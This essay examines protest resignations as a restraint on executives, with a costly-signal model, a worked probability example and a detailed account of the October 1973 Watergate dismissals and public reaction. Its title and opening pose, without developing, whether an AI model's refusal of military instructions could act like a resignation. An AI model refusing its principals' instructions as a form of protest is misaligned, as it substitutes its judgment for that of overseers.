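# How protest resignations restrain executives, and whether an AI refusal could do the same

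## What a protest resignation is and why a costly exit is believed

A protest resignation is a departure from office because of an order or a policy, with the reason stated in public or to people who will make it public. Writers on government treat it as a restraint on the executive from within. An attorney general who resigns rather than carry out an instruction is harder for a president to ignore than an opposition senator. In October 1973, the two most senior officials in the Justice Department left office over Richard Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. Most protest resignations have achieved far less than those departures did, and many officials who disagreed with a policy have left without saying so.

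The US military now uses AI models, and a model can decline an instruction. Whether such a refusal could restrain an executive, as a person's resignation sometimes does, depends on how protest resignations work, and above all on why people believe someone who quits.

### What counts as resigning in protest

In a protest resignation, an official leaves and publicly states the objection. Charles Frankel, the assistant secretary of state for educational and cultural affairs, resigned in November 1967, writing in his letter only that he wanted to return to private life. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Official Resigns in Dismay*, his associates told reporters that he was dismayed by Vietnam policy and even more by Congress's failure to fund cultural attachés abroad. Frankel did not put his name to either objection, so his was a quiet departure.

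The same distinction separates two generals whom Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College compares in The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice*. Gregory Newbold of the Marines retired in 2002, citing family reasons. Four years later he said he regretted not having spoken publicly against invading Iraq. John Batiste of the Army turned down a third star in 2005 and asked to retire, citing his opposition to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and to Iraq policy. Although the war troubled both men, only Batiste's exit counts as a protest.

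In a dismissal, the superior decides and picks the moment. In 2019 the secretary of the Navy and an admiral of the SEALs, the Navy's special forces, threatened to resign if President Trump kept interfering in the discipline of Eddie Gallagher, a SEAL convicted of posing for a photograph with a corpse. Neither resigned, but the secretary was dismissed anyway and Gallagher kept his SEAL pin. An official who refuses an order knowing that dismissal will follow is a borderline case, because they have accepted the loss of their job even if somebody else signs the dismissal letter.

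A leaker keeps the job and hides the name, and pays only if caught.

Refusal means declining to carry out an instruction, and a person can refuse without resigning. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which Chiu cites, instructs service members to refuse clearly illegal orders. Officials can also object while keeping their jobs, and the State Department set up a "Dissent Channel" for this purpose after Vietnam. Eric Rubin, a career ambassador, told the British diplomat Hall Hall that he and 12 colleagues used it in 1993 to object to policy on Bosnia (*Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, 2021). The secretary of state met them, told them he had already weighed their arguments, and kept to his decision.

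Scholars define protest resignations differently, which affects how many they count. Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, whose book *Resignation in Protest* (1975) is the main historical study, required criticism that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", made between six months before the departure and two years after it. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, pointed out that Thomas Jefferson counts as a silent resigner under this rule. Jefferson left Washington's cabinet in 1793, kept his criticism private while encouraging James Madison to publish, and came back to lead the opposition party to power. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, used a much broader definition that included any resignation with some indication that disagreement with the administration motivated it.

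### Exit, voice and the habit of leaving politely

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished two responses to a firm, an organisation or a country that has gone wrong: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means speaking up to try to fix it. Ordinary exit communicates very little. The settlers and emigrants in Hirschman's chapter on America had no thought of improving the places they left. But he noticed that people can leave so conspicuously that their leaving comes close to voice, and gave the hippies as an example. A protest resignation is likewise an exit meant to be heard, though the objector can no longer argue from inside the organisation.

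Hirschman thought Americans were fond of exit, so he was puzzled by the "extreme reluctance of Americans in public office to resign" over policy. Weisband and Franck's *Resignation in Protest* measures that reluctance. It covers people who served between 1900 and 1970 as assistant secretaries or higher in federal departments, or in senior White House posts. After excluding those who seemed to have left because of illness or age, 389 people remained who had resigned by choice. According to Martin Herz's review in the Foreign Service Journal (1975), 355 of them left without any trace of public protest, and 34, or 8.7 per cent, protested. Time's review of the book compared the Americans to guests at a bad party who are too polite to say so. Of 78 British resigners screened in the same way, 42 protested when they left.

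The later careers differed too.

| | Protested | Left quietly |
|---|---|---|
| US: returned to an equal or higher post | 1 of 34 (3%) | 73 of 355 (20.6%) |
| US: returned to government in any capacity | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Britain: returned to an equal or higher post | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 15 of 36 (41.7%) |

Weisband and Franck read this as a penalty for speaking out. An American who protests on leaving forfeits a political career, while a British minister returns to a seat in Parliament, keeps a platform there and waits for the next government. The gap between American protesters and quiet resigners is very unlikely to be chance. If protesters had returned at the quiet resigners' rate, at most one in a group of 34 would have returned only about four times in a thousand.

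The protest may not have caused the gap. Shapiro objected that protesters may have failed to return because the administration changed, or because they were too disillusioned to want to work in government again. He also thought open-mindedness might explain some of the quiet resigners' success. The 8.7 per cent is a share of everyone who resigned, including people who had no disagreement and left to earn more, so it is not the share of objectors who spoke up. Nobody has that figure, because objectors who stay silent are hard to identify. The study also covers only political appointees. Weisband and Franck thought career civil servants should stay silent except in the most dire circumstances.

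More recent counts are higher. Clark found more than a hundred principled resignations in Trump's first term, 55 of them by full-time federal employees: 21 civil servants, 7 Obama appointees and 27 Trump appointees. Common Dreams reported that the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington documented dozens of public protest resignations in his second term, a level the group called "without known precedent". Clark's impression is that the first-term number is much higher than in earlier administrations, but she knows of no comparable list for them. Her definition is also looser than Weisband and Franck's, so it would include people theirs excludes.

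### How a resignation reaches the executive

A resignation can press on the executive through four channels.

A protest resignation is credible because the official gives something up by leaving. Hall Hall ended a 33-year diplomatic career when she resigned in December 2019 from her job explaining Brexit to American audiences. Generals and admirals lose less materially than it appears. Chiu notes that resignation is materially equivalent to early retirement for them, since they forgo future pension increases and cut a symbolic tie to the service. She concludes that the loss is real but too small to excuse all of them staying silent.

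Stated reasons tell observers why an official left. Without them, observers have to guess, and may assume that an early retirement was routine. Hall Hall wrote in her letter that she believed her job had come to require "half-truths" about Brexit, in breach of her duty to act with integrity. Chiu adds that stated reasons also matter to the colleagues who stay, because they need to know what someone senior would not accept. Officials don't always resign to stop a policy. In the letters and op-eds that Clark collected, some wanted only to avoid taking part, others wanted distance from the president's rhetoric, and others had concluded that staying was futile.

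The press reports a resigner's reasons to people who can act on them, and it gives more coverage to senior officials. Herz thought that a high official's resignation could start a scandal and a debate, while a junior career officer's would achieve nothing beyond that officer's peace of mind. Rubin was harsher, telling Hall Hall that a resigner can expect to be a "One Day Wonder", with an op-ed and perhaps a think-tank talk. Shapiro argued that a president often cannot answer a resigner's public criticism on the merits without disclosing secrets, and so attacks the resigner instead, leaving the public to learn less than it might have.

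Congress and the courts can call witnesses, demand documents, withhold money and block orders, which newspaper readers cannot do. Shapiro saw this as the main reason Britain and America differ. A British opposition has few institutional means of finding out what the government is doing, so it depends on ministers who defect. Congress has standing powers of oversight, and an official can trigger them without resigning. In 2019 an anonymous intelligence official reported Trump's phone call with a foreign leader to an inspector general, through a statutory procedure for bringing urgent complaints to Congress. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. No protest resignation in Clark's collection is on record as having had that much effect.

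A resignation also has an operational effect, separate from the four channels. An order that needs a particular person's signature or labour stalls when that person withholds it, whatever anyone believes about the resignation, until the executive finds a willing substitute. While deciding whether to resign, Hall Hall worried that people with fewer scruples would replace her. Erica Newland, a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, stayed on to narrow Trump's executive orders because she believed narrower orders did less harm. By Clark's account, she later decided that she and her colleagues should have withheld their services entirely, because their careful drafting had made the ban on travellers from several Muslim countries easier for courts to accept. Her departure alone would hardly have mattered, but the departure of the whole office would have. Clark finds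 the power of collective action clearest when a group of powerful officials threatens to resign together.

### When leaving is evidence

Anyone can say that an order is wrong, whether or not they believe it. Economists call an act a costly signal when observers believe it because someone without the claimed conviction would not have accepted the loss it brings. A loss therefore makes an act convincing only if it would have deterred people who lack the conviction.

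Consider an official who has received a disputed order. Let *c* be what leaving costs: salary, pension, the chance of a later post. Let *g* be what anyone at all could gain from a noisy exit, such as a book contract, a television job or credit with the other party. Let *v* be what it is worth, to a person who truly objects, to have no part in the order. An official without the conviction leaves only if *g* is larger than *c*. One who has it leaves if *g* + *v* is larger than *c*. The exit therefore tells the two apart only when

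*g* < *c* < *g* + *v*

If *c* is below *g*, both kinds of official leave, so an observer learns nothing from a resignation. If *c* is above *g* + *v*, neither kind leaves, and an observer learns nothing when no one resigns, because even sincere objectors stay.

Weisband and Franck feared the second failure in Washington, and they wanted to reduce what officials lose by protesting. They proposed a constitutional amendment under which presidents would choose their cabinets from sitting members of Congress, who would keep their seats and so still have a job if they resigned from the cabinet. The inequality implies that a smaller penalty leads more sincere officials to protest, but past some point it leads ambitious ones to protest too, and each resignation is then weaker evidence. There is a hint of this in the British figures. Where protesters return to office as often as ministers who resign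 quietly, protesting adds almost no penalty on average, so the only evidence left is the minister's willingness to give up the post.

Hirschman's successors disagree about whether an easy exit is a strength. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disputes the conclusion some scholars draw from formal models that power comes only from being able to leave with little loss, and argues that people whose exits are constrained are the ones who organise and speak. Both sides can be right about resignations. An official with three job offers can credibly threaten to leave, but observers will infer less from that official's departure than from the departure of someone with nowhere to go.

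### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an observer knows that a president has given a contested order and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is wrongful. The observer also thinks a certain official would have a 30 per cent chance of resigning if the order is wrongful and a 2 per cent chance if it is proper. The official then resigns.

The observer should multiply the initial odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the act is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here the ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.02, or 15. A 20 per cent probability is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 15 gives odds of 3.75, which is a probability of 3.75/4.75, or about 79 per cent. If a second official with the same habits resigns, having decided independently, the odds rise by another factor of 15 to 56.25 and the probability to about 98 per cent.

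A resignation can be convincing even if the official was unlikely to resign. At 0.30, this one would go along with a wrongful order more often than not. The resignation is convincing because the 0.02 is so small, and it quickly becomes less convincing as that figure rises. The table keeps the 20 per cent starting point and varies the circumstances.

| Illustrative case | Likelihood ratio of all the evidence | Belief that the order is wrongful |
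|---|---|---|
| One resignation (0.30 against 0.02) | 15 | 79% |
| Two resignations, decided independently | 225 | 98% |
| Two, with a one-in-ten chance that the second official simply follows the first | 47 | 92% |
| Two, with an even chance that the second simply follows | 19 | 83% |
| One, when leaving is profitable (0.30 against 0.10) | 3 | 43% |
| One of ten officials who saw the order; nine stay | 0.73 | 15% |
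| The same, where officials hardly ever resign (0.03 against 0.002) | 11.6 | 74% |

If a second official would follow the first out of friendship or party loyalty, whatever the order was, the second resignation adds no evidence about the order. Even a small chance of this removes most of the evidence it would otherwise add. Colleagues who leave as a group also share the blame and keep each other company, which makes leaving easier for each of them. Rubin's account of the Dissent Channel fits this pattern, although signing a memo is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. By his account, 13 people with direct knowledge of Bosnia got a respectful hearing in 1993, while the nearly 1,000 who signed a memo against Trump's travel ban in 2017 confirmed the administration's suspicion of a hostile "deep state". A joint walkout does more to stop the work than a single resignation, but each person's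 exit does less to persuade anyone who suspects a faction.

Profit from resigning raises the 0.02 probability that an official would leave over a proper order. If a publisher would pay for a dramatic memoir, that probability might be 0.10, and one resignation would then raise the observer's belief that the order was improper to only 43 per cent. At 0.30, the ratio is 1 and the resignation should not change the observer's belief at all. This is why disputes about a resignation so quickly become disputes about the person. Hall Hall reports that critics call civil servants who resign on principle "no-hopers" whose careers were going nowhere, or accuse them of political motives. In the model, the first charge implies a low *c* and the second a high *g*. Hall Hall responds to both by pointing to her interviewees' records of distinguished service and their lack of earlier political activity.

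Poor judgement does the same damage as greed. A resignation can show that an official objected strongly enough to give up the job, but not that the objection was right. Someone who sincerely objects to many proper orders also has a high false-alarm rate. Shapiro made this criticism of Weisband and Franck, who admired "ethical autonomy" whatever its object. They praised Harold Ickes for leaving Truman's cabinet on moral grounds and ruled out self-interest, reasoning that he was too old to run for president. Truman remembered Ickes as a man who wanted the presidency "in the worst way" and had been notorious for "resigning" from Roosevelt's cabinet whenever he failed to get his way. Truman had his own reasons for saying so, but if he was right about the habit, observers in the 1940s should have learned little from another Ickes resignation.

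The last two rows concern the people who stay, whose decisions are also evidence. If ten officials saw the order, and each would have resigned over a wrongful one with probability 0.30, then about three should have gone. A single departure therefore leaves the observer slightly less worried than before. This result rests on the strong assumptions that all ten knew of the order, that it fell within their business and that each decided alone. George Ball, Lyndon Johnson's under secretary of state and the best-known dove in his administration, later explained that Vietnam took up perhaps five per cent of his time and "simply wasn't my responsibility". Where officials reason like Ball, and where speaking out ends careers, the chance of resigning is tiny even when an order is plainly wrong. Weisband and Franck deplored this American habit of silence, but it means that the nine who stay reveal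 almost nothing, and the one who goes is nearly as persuasive as if nobody else had seen the order.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that the observer has heard the official's objection, but many observers never do. Newbold's objection to the Iraq war reached the public four years late. British officials remain bound by the Official Secrets Act after they leave. When the foreign secretary Anthony Eden resigned in 1938, he made his disagreement clear but kept silent about the incident that had brought matters to a head, Neville Chamberlain's rebuff of a secret diplomatic approach from Roosevelt. His audience had to judge the disagreement without the fact that best supported it.

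It also assumes that the observer lacked evidence and cares about what the evidence shows. Weisband and Franck believed that open opposition from Ball, or from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, would have rallied dissent against the Vietnam War and given it respectable leaders. Herz replied in the Foreign Service Journal that a lack of information had never held back the war's opponents, and that even the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, changed few minds. Observers may also accept that an order was improper and still approve of it.

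Finally, a protest resignation works only if someone who believes it has the power to act. Rubin recalled the officials who resigned in protest over the decision to invade Iraq and judged that they had "no impact on the rush to war". They had given up their jobs and explained why, and newspapers had reported it. But Congress had authorised the war the previous October, and the only people who could still stop it were the ones who had ordered it.

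## October 1973: the refusals, the resignations and how they became public

The officials who resigned over Iraq had nobody in power to take up their case. In October 1973, the Senate was already involved in the dispute before anyone resigned, because it had confirmed the attorney general only after he promised not to interfere with the special prosecutor.

### Richardson's promise

The dispute began in 1972, when men working for Richard Nixon's re-election broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. The FBI linked the break-in to the White House. Attorney General Richard Kleindienst left office in April 1973, and Nixon nominated Elliot Richardson to succeed him. The Senate Judiciary Committee insisted on a special prosecutor before it would confirm him. Richardson, the senators and Nixon settled on Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor who had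 been John F. Kennedy's solicitor general, the official who argues the government's cases before the Supreme Court.

Richardson told the senators that he would not "countermand or interfere with" the prosecutor's decisions, and that Cox would have full authority to contest claims of executive privilege, the president's asserted right to keep his communications confidential. He also issued a Justice Department regulation, worked out with the committee, that allowed Cox to be dismissed only for "extraordinary improprieties". District judge Gesell (1973), who later ruled on Cox's dismissal in *Nader v. Bork*, held that the regulation had the force of law but the pledges to the Senate did not.

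The regulation applied to anyone who ran the department, but Richardson's pledge was personal. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, had also given one, endorsing the same language about improprieties when the Senate confirmed him in September.

### The tapes and Nixon's offer

In July a former White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, told the Senate's Watergate committee that a secret system recorded Nixon's conversations. Witnesses had already told Cox that they had talked with Nixon about covering up the break-in, so the recordings could show whether they were telling the truth. Cox asked for the tapes directly, then through Richardson, then in court. A district court and a court of appeals ruled for him. Nixon had until midnight on Friday 19 October to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to *'Cool' President Survives the Crisis Week* (Seigenthaler, 1973).

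Nixon offered a compromise instead of appealing. He would prepare a summary of the tapes, and John Stennis, a respected Democratic senator from Mississippi, would listen to them and vouch for the summary. An essay on the history website Bunk reports that Richardson thought the proposal was sound, and he tried to persuade Cox to accept it.

Robert Byrd, a Democratic senator who had until then urged restraint towards Nixon, explained Cox's refusal in a Senate speech the following week (Congressional Record, 1973). Cox needed evidence for criminal trials, while a summary might satisfy the Senate committee, which wanted information for writing laws and had lost its own lawsuit for the tapes. A criminal court was unlikely to accept a written summary while the recordings existed, and nobody could cross-examine Nixon about what he had left out. Byrd warned that prosecutions of Nixon's former aides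 might collapse as a result. The offer also excluded handwritten notes and memoranda, which he thought might matter more than the tapes.

Nixon's lawyer Charles Alan Wright then added the condition that Cox seek no more tapes. Richardson thought this unreasonable and had never agreed to put it to Cox. On Friday evening Nixon ordered Richardson in writing to impose it. Richardson telephoned Cox and read him the letter, but said he was not giving Cox the order. This was a day before Richardson's famous refusal to fire Cox.

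Cox chose to disobey Nixon and stay in his post rather than resign, which left Nixon to remove him. At a televised press conference on Saturday, Cox rejected the Stennis plan and said he would go back to court for the tapes. "I ought to explain what was happening", he told reporters, in footage held by Reuters (1973).

### Saturday afternoon

The fullest account of the next few hours inside the Justice Department is *Remembering Watergate* (Ruckelshaus, 2009), a speech Ruckelshaus gave to former federal prosecutors 36 years later. He got some details wrong, such as placing Butterfield's disclosure in June, but his order of events matches the letters and newspapers of 1973.

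Right after Cox finished speaking, Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, called Richardson and told him that Nixon wanted Cox fired. Richardson asked to see Nixon, and at their meeting he refused to fire Cox and resigned. He was back in his office before five o'clock and was telling Ruckelshaus and Solicitor General Robert Bork about the meeting when Haig called again, this time for Ruckelshaus.

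Ruckelshaus had known since Monday that the order might come. He told Haig that he had thought about it all week and that Cox had done nothing wrong. He was in a good position to judge, because as acting director of the FBI that spring and summer he had dealt with Cox almost daily. During those months Haig used to complain to him that the investigation was straying from Watergate. Ruckelshaus recalled in the Washington Secretary of State's *The Conscience of "Mr. Clean"* that when he passed these complaints on, Cox nearly always backed off.

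Haig replied that war had broken out in the Middle East two weeks earlier and that Nixon could not risk a setback at home. He told Ruckelshaus to fire Cox now and, if he was still troubled, resign the next week. He also reminded him that the order came from his commander in chief. Ruckelshaus answered that he would gladly wait a week to resign if Nixon would wait a week to give the order. Haig was not interested and asked whether Bork was around. His refusal to wait suggests that the war was not the main reason for the hurry.

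Bork telephoned Haig from Ruckelshaus's office and said he would fire Cox. He believed that a president had the power to dismiss Cox and that he himself was only carrying out the president's decision. The regulation limiting Cox's removal weakens this argument because it was still in force, and Gesell later found that Bork had broken it.

Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both urged Bork to comply if his conscience allowed it. Ruckelshaus said they were "frankly worried about the stability of the government". Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned over bribery earlier that month, and Congress had not yet confirmed a successor. As solicitor general, Bork was third and last in the department's line of command, so nobody knew what would happen if he refused too.

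Richardson and Ruckelshaus's advice to Bork shows that they were not trying to prevent Cox's dismissal. If they had been, the obvious course was to ask him to refuse too. Neither would carry out the order himself, but both preferred that a colleague do it rather than leave the Justice Department without a head. Their refusals did almost nothing to obstruct the dismissal. Haig first asked for it in the middle of the day, and the White House was announcing it by 8:25 that evening.

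### What the letters say and leave out

The White House released Richardson's resignation letter, which is about 350 words long, with Nixon's *Letter Accepting the Resignation of Elliot L. Richardson as Attorney General* (1973). Richardson spends most of his letter recounting his promises, quoting what he said before and during his confirmation hearings, and concludes that he could not carry out the order "in the light of these firm and repeated commitments". He then thanks Nixon for appointing him to a series of important posts and wishes him increasing success in the rest of his presidency.

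In his resignation letter, Richardson does not name Cox or mention Watergate, the tapes, or Friday's instruction and his refusal to pass it on to Cox. He doesn't call the order illegal or even mistaken, and he says he fully respects Nixon's reasons. Someone who read only this letter would learn that the attorney general had made a promise he could not break, but not why Nixon wanted him to break it.

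The letter was weak as an accusation but very hard to answer. Anyone could check the promise against the Senate's hearings, and Nixon could not dispute it without suggesting that his own nominee had misled the Senate. Shapiro complained that presidents respond to protest resignations by attacking the resigner, but Nixon replied to this one with a single sentence of deep regret. His press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, repeated Richardson's explanation, telling reporters that the attorney general felt unable to act because of what he had promised the Senate.

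Ruckelshaus also wrote a letter, which he released himself because the White House published no correspondence with him, as Kilpatrick (1973) reported in the next morning's Washington Post, in *Nixon Forces Firing of Cox; Richardson, Ruckelshaus Quit*. He refused more out of conscience than because of a promise. He still described it that way in 2017, when reporters asked him to compare his refusal with that of Sally Yates, the acting attorney general whom Donald Trump dismissed over his travel ban. He thought Yates seemed to be arguing points of law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After Yates firing, Nixon's 'Saturday Night Massacre' is recalled*.

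In his *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director*, Nixon (1973) told Bork that the government could not function if executive branch employees were free to ignore a president's instructions. This is the best case against all three men, and Byrd told the Senate that he would ordinarily agree with it completely. But he objected to this particular instruction, which required Cox to stop using the courts to get evidence from the man he was investigating.

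In his two-sentence letter to Cox, Bork first states that he has become acting attorney general, citing the law, and then dismisses Cox "as instructed by the President". The regulation allowed dismissal only for extraordinary impropriety. Bork did not allege any, and he later admitted in court that there had been none.

### Did Ruckelshaus resign?

Accounts have differed ever since that night, and the confusion started at the White House.

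| Source | Date | How Ruckelshaus left |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler's announcement | 20 October 1973 | Nixon "discharged" him |
| Nixon's letter to Bork | 20 October 1973 | He resigned and Nixon accepted |
| Associated Press, in the Southern Illinoisan (1973) | 21 October 1973 | Nixon fired him |
| Gesell | 14 November 1973 | "Discharged" for refusing to dismiss Cox |
| Ruckelshaus | 2009 | He sent his resignation over with Richardson's |

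According to the documents, Ruckelshaus resigned and was not dismissed. Nixon's letter should settle the question, because Nixon had the authority to dismiss him or accept his resignation, signed the letter the same day, and relied on the two vacancies it described to make Bork acting attorney general. Ziegler was a spokesman describing a confused afternoon, and Gesell mentioned the point only as background that did not affect his decision.

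Ruckelshaus remembered the White House correcting its story three days later, but Kilpatrick had already reported on Sunday morning that Ziegler and Nixon's letter disagreed about whether he had resigned or been fired. Ruckelshaus enjoyed the muddle, and said that he claimed one or the other depending on the audience. He also thought it made no difference, because Haig had made it clear that he would lose his job if he disobeyed. He accepted that loss when he refused.

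### From the evening news to the Sunday papers

The public already knew about the dispute when Nixon dismissed Cox on Saturday. On Friday evening NBC's news had covered the deadline for an appeal and the attempt by Richardson and Cox to find a compromise, according to an abstract in the Vanderbilt Television News Archive. Nixon announced the Stennis plan and the ban on further demands that night. On Saturday, before the dismissal, much of the country watched Cox explain on television why he would not comply. Time called him "deceptively mild-mannered" and said his objections had moved millions of people.

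At 8:25 p.m. Ziegler read a statement in the White House press room. Nixon had dismissed Cox, abolished the special prosecutor's office and returned its work to the Justice Department. Richardson had resigned, and Ruckelshaus had also left office. Ziegler said that Cox had defied Nixon "at a time of serious world crisis", the same argument Haig had tried on Ruckelshaus a few hours earlier.

Shortly afterwards FBI agents sealed Cox's headquarters on K Street and the offices of Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had run the FBI until July. An FBI spokesman told the Post that the agents had gone in at the White House's request, and a Justice Department official said they were there to make sure nobody took anything out. According to Kilpatrick, the agents told Cox's staff that they could remove only personal papers. Byrd, relying on other newspaper reports, told the Senate that the staff could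 not take even those. The agents' presence gave reporters something to describe besides a personnel dispute, and neither Richardson nor Ruckelshaus played any part in it.

The two men who resigned said very little publicly that night. Richardson spent an hour or so from about eight o'clock telephoning relatives, friends and associates. Reporters at the Justice Department asked repeatedly for interviews, but a spokesman, John Hushen, told them that neither man wanted to come out and talk. Bork gave them one sentence, saying he had carried out the president's directive.

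In a statement that evening, Cox said it was now for Congress, and ultimately the American people, to decide whether theirs would remain "a government of laws and not of men". Richardson had explained in his letter why he personally could not act, but Cox appealed to the people who could respond and told them what was at stake for them.

The television networks ran special programmes that night and reported many angry calls. By Sunday morning the story filled the front pages. The Chicago Tribune (1973) printed photographs of Cox gesturing at his press conference and Richardson waving as he left the Justice Department. In the Post, Kilpatrick called the events the most traumatic upheaval of the affair and raised the possibility of impeachment in the same article.

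The White House tried to answer on Sunday, when Melvin Laird, Nixon's domestic affairs adviser, went on the television programme Meet the Press and called the tapes compromise "a tremendous victory" for Cox. Richardson did not join the argument until Tuesday, 23 October, when he held a press conference. Haig and Wright briefed reporters for Nixon the same day. So for the first three days, while the telegrams poured in, the public knew Richardson's reasons mainly from his letter and Ziegler's summary of it.

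We cannot use the coverage alone to separate the effect of the resignations from that of Cox's press conference, his dismissal, the closing of his office and the FBI agents, which were all part of the same news that weekend. But the resignations meant that the objections no longer came only from Cox, whose ties to the Kennedys let the White House call him a partisan. Nixon himself had chosen Richardson and Ruckelshaus for one senior post after another.

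### What each man gave up

Richardson resigned as attorney general after less than five months. He had already run the departments of Defense and of Health, Education and Welfare, so he was giving up a career near the top of Nixon's government. He returned to government fairly soon, and Gerald Ford later made him secretary of commerce. He became the first American to hold four cabinet posts, as the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Elliot Lee* records.

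Ruckelshaus had been deputy attorney general for 23 days. He told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that he had felt no hesitation, because what Nixon was asking was fundamentally wrong. He believed that because a president is elected and his appointees are not, an appointee should not resign over a lost argument, but only over an order he cannot in good conscience carry out. If he held to that rule in office, his resignation was good evidence about the order, since he would have stayed through most disagreements.

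Ruckelshaus found the aftermath harder than the decision. Thousands of letters and telegrams arrived, then the reporters lost interest, and he needed about nine months to steady his family and his own life. From 1976 he was a senior vice president of the large forest-products company Weyerhaeuser, according to Time's *William D. Ruckelshaus*. In 1983 Ronald Reagan asked him to run the Environmental Protection Agency a second time. In *Letter Accepting the Resignation of William D. Ruckelshaus as Administrator*, Reagan (1984) praised his "thoughtfulness and personal integrity". By then the refusal had become an asset, and employers repeatedly called on him to make them respectable, as Jacobson (2020) recalled in *Lives* after his death.

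Cox took the smallest material risk. He lost a temporary job, which he never asked to have back, and returned to Harvard, where he had been a professor since 1946. He taught there until 1984, according to the dates in The Independent's *Archibald Cox*.

These careers were very different from those of the protesters in Weisband and Franck's study, only one of whom returned to an equal or higher post. The study's figures stop in 1970, and two later cases are too few to overturn them. Both resigners were also on the side that won, because Nixon himself resigned within ten months. They could not have counted on that on the Saturday afternoon. Ruckelshaus had predicted on the Monday that the public would not tolerate Cox's dismissal, but also that Nixon would never go through with it.

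Bork, who obeyed, stayed in the department as acting attorney general. The blog Past Daily claims that Nixon promised him a Supreme Court seat as a reward, but a blog is weak evidence, and Nixon's letter to him contains no such offer. Reagan nominated Bork to the court in 1987, and the Senate rejected him.

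## October and November 1973: how the public and Congress responded

Ruckelshaus was right that the public would not tolerate Cox's dismissal, but the White House was slow to realize it. Time reported that Nixon's aides had been almost certain Cox would reject the Stennis plan and had hoped he would then resign quietly. On Sunday they were still assuring Nixon that they had the crisis under control, but two days later he gave up the tapes.

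### Telegrams and telephone calls

Published counts of the telegrams differ severalfold, mainly because they cover different places and periods. The lowest comes from NBC, which reported on Monday 22 October that more than 50,000 telegrams had reached Capitol Hill that day. Retro Report replays the broadcast in a documentary. The History website's *What Was the Saturday Night Massacre* uses the same number for the whole protest, which greatly understates its size. Another common figure is 150,000 within two days. That is plausible if it includes telegrams to the White House and other offices, because the total had passed 220,000 by Wednesday.

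| Count | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50,000 | Telegrams to Capitol Hill | Monday 22 October only |
| Over 220,000 | Telegrams to Washington | Up to Wednesday 24 October |
| 275,000 | Telegrams calling for Nixon's resignation or impeachment | About a week |
| Over 3,000,000 | Messages of all kinds to the capital | Five weeks |

The middle two figures are from *The Crisis*, Time's account of the week. The last is from a survey of congressional offices and Western Union, published in Time's *How the Nixon Mail is Running*.

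Almost all the messages were hostile to Nixon. Democratic senator John Tunney counted 1,299 telegrams for impeachment and one against. Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican, had 279 for and six against, Time reported. The White House, usually quick to publicise messages of support, said it had not counted its messages.

People who send telegrams are not a cross-section of the country, and the polls taken that week were much less lopsided than the telegrams. But some callers were people a politician would not have expected to hear from. David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, told the House about a woman who had phoned him at half past midnight on Saturday to ask him to support impeachment. A year earlier, more than eight months pregnant, she had handed out leaflets for Nixon's re-election. Clarence Long of Maryland said that his district had voted for Nixon by a margin of 75 per cent. On Monday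 he took 239 calls, 200 of them for impeachment. Both speeches are in the Congressional Record (1973) for 23 October.

### What the polls measured

Gallup interviewed people across the country from 19 to 22 October. Its *More Said 'Fire Nixon' After Nixon Fired Cox* compares answers from before and after the dismissal. The table also includes polls by Oliver Quayle for NBC, reported in Brewminate's *Watergate and Nixon's Saturday Night Massacre*, and by Daniel Yankelovich, reported in Time's *The Voters*.

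| Pollster | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Summer 1973 | 18% for compelling Nixon to leave office |
| Yankelovich | August 1973 | 30% for resignation or impeachment |
| Gallup | 19–20 October | About 30% for impeachment and removal |
| Gallup | 21–22 October | 45% for impeachment and removal |
| Quayle | Within a week of the dismissal | 44% for impeachment, 43% against, 13% undecided |
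| Gallup | Later in October | 28% for impeachment and removal |
| Gallup | Early November | 38% for impeachment and removal |
| Yankelovich | November 1973 | 39% for resignation or impeachment |
| Yankelovich | Spring 1974 | 55% for resignation or impeachment |

The 15-point jump in Gallup's October poll is the best evidence that the weekend changed opinion, but it rests on fewer interviews than it seems to. Support for removal was 33 per cent across the whole poll. If it was 30 per cent before the dismissal and 45 per cent after, about four-fifths of the interviews must have come before. In a sample of 1,500, a typical size for a national poll, that would leave about 300 people interviewed afterwards. A 15-point jump would still be very unlikely to arise by chance, but true support after the dismissal could easily have been 40 or 50 per cent.

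The Quayle poll, often cited as the first in which more Americans supported impeachment than opposed it, showed a lead of one point, which is effectively a tie. The result is also hard to compare with Gallup's, because Gallup combined impeachment with removal by asking whether Nixon should be "impeached and compelled to leave the presidency". The House can impeach, or formally accuse, a president by a simple majority, but removal takes two-thirds of the Senate. Some people will have wanted a trial without having decided whether Nixon should be removed.

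Support for removal fell to 28 per cent later in October. Gallup attributed this to Nixon's agreement to release the tapes, his press conference on 26 October and a diplomatic success with the Soviet Union. By early November support had risen to 38 per cent, and it stayed at 35 or above until Gallup last asked the question, in May 1974.

Nixon's approval rating also fell, to 27 per cent, with 60 per cent disapproving. Newspapers published the figures on 3 November, but Gallup had taken the poll two weeks earlier (*Saturday November 3, 1973*, 1973), around the weekend of the dismissal. A month later a Harris poll put his approval at 37 per cent, according to Axios' *Just wait* (2017), which quotes an article by Frank Rich in New York magazine. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, but nobody could have been confident from them that December that Nixon would lose the presidency.

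### Tuesday in the House

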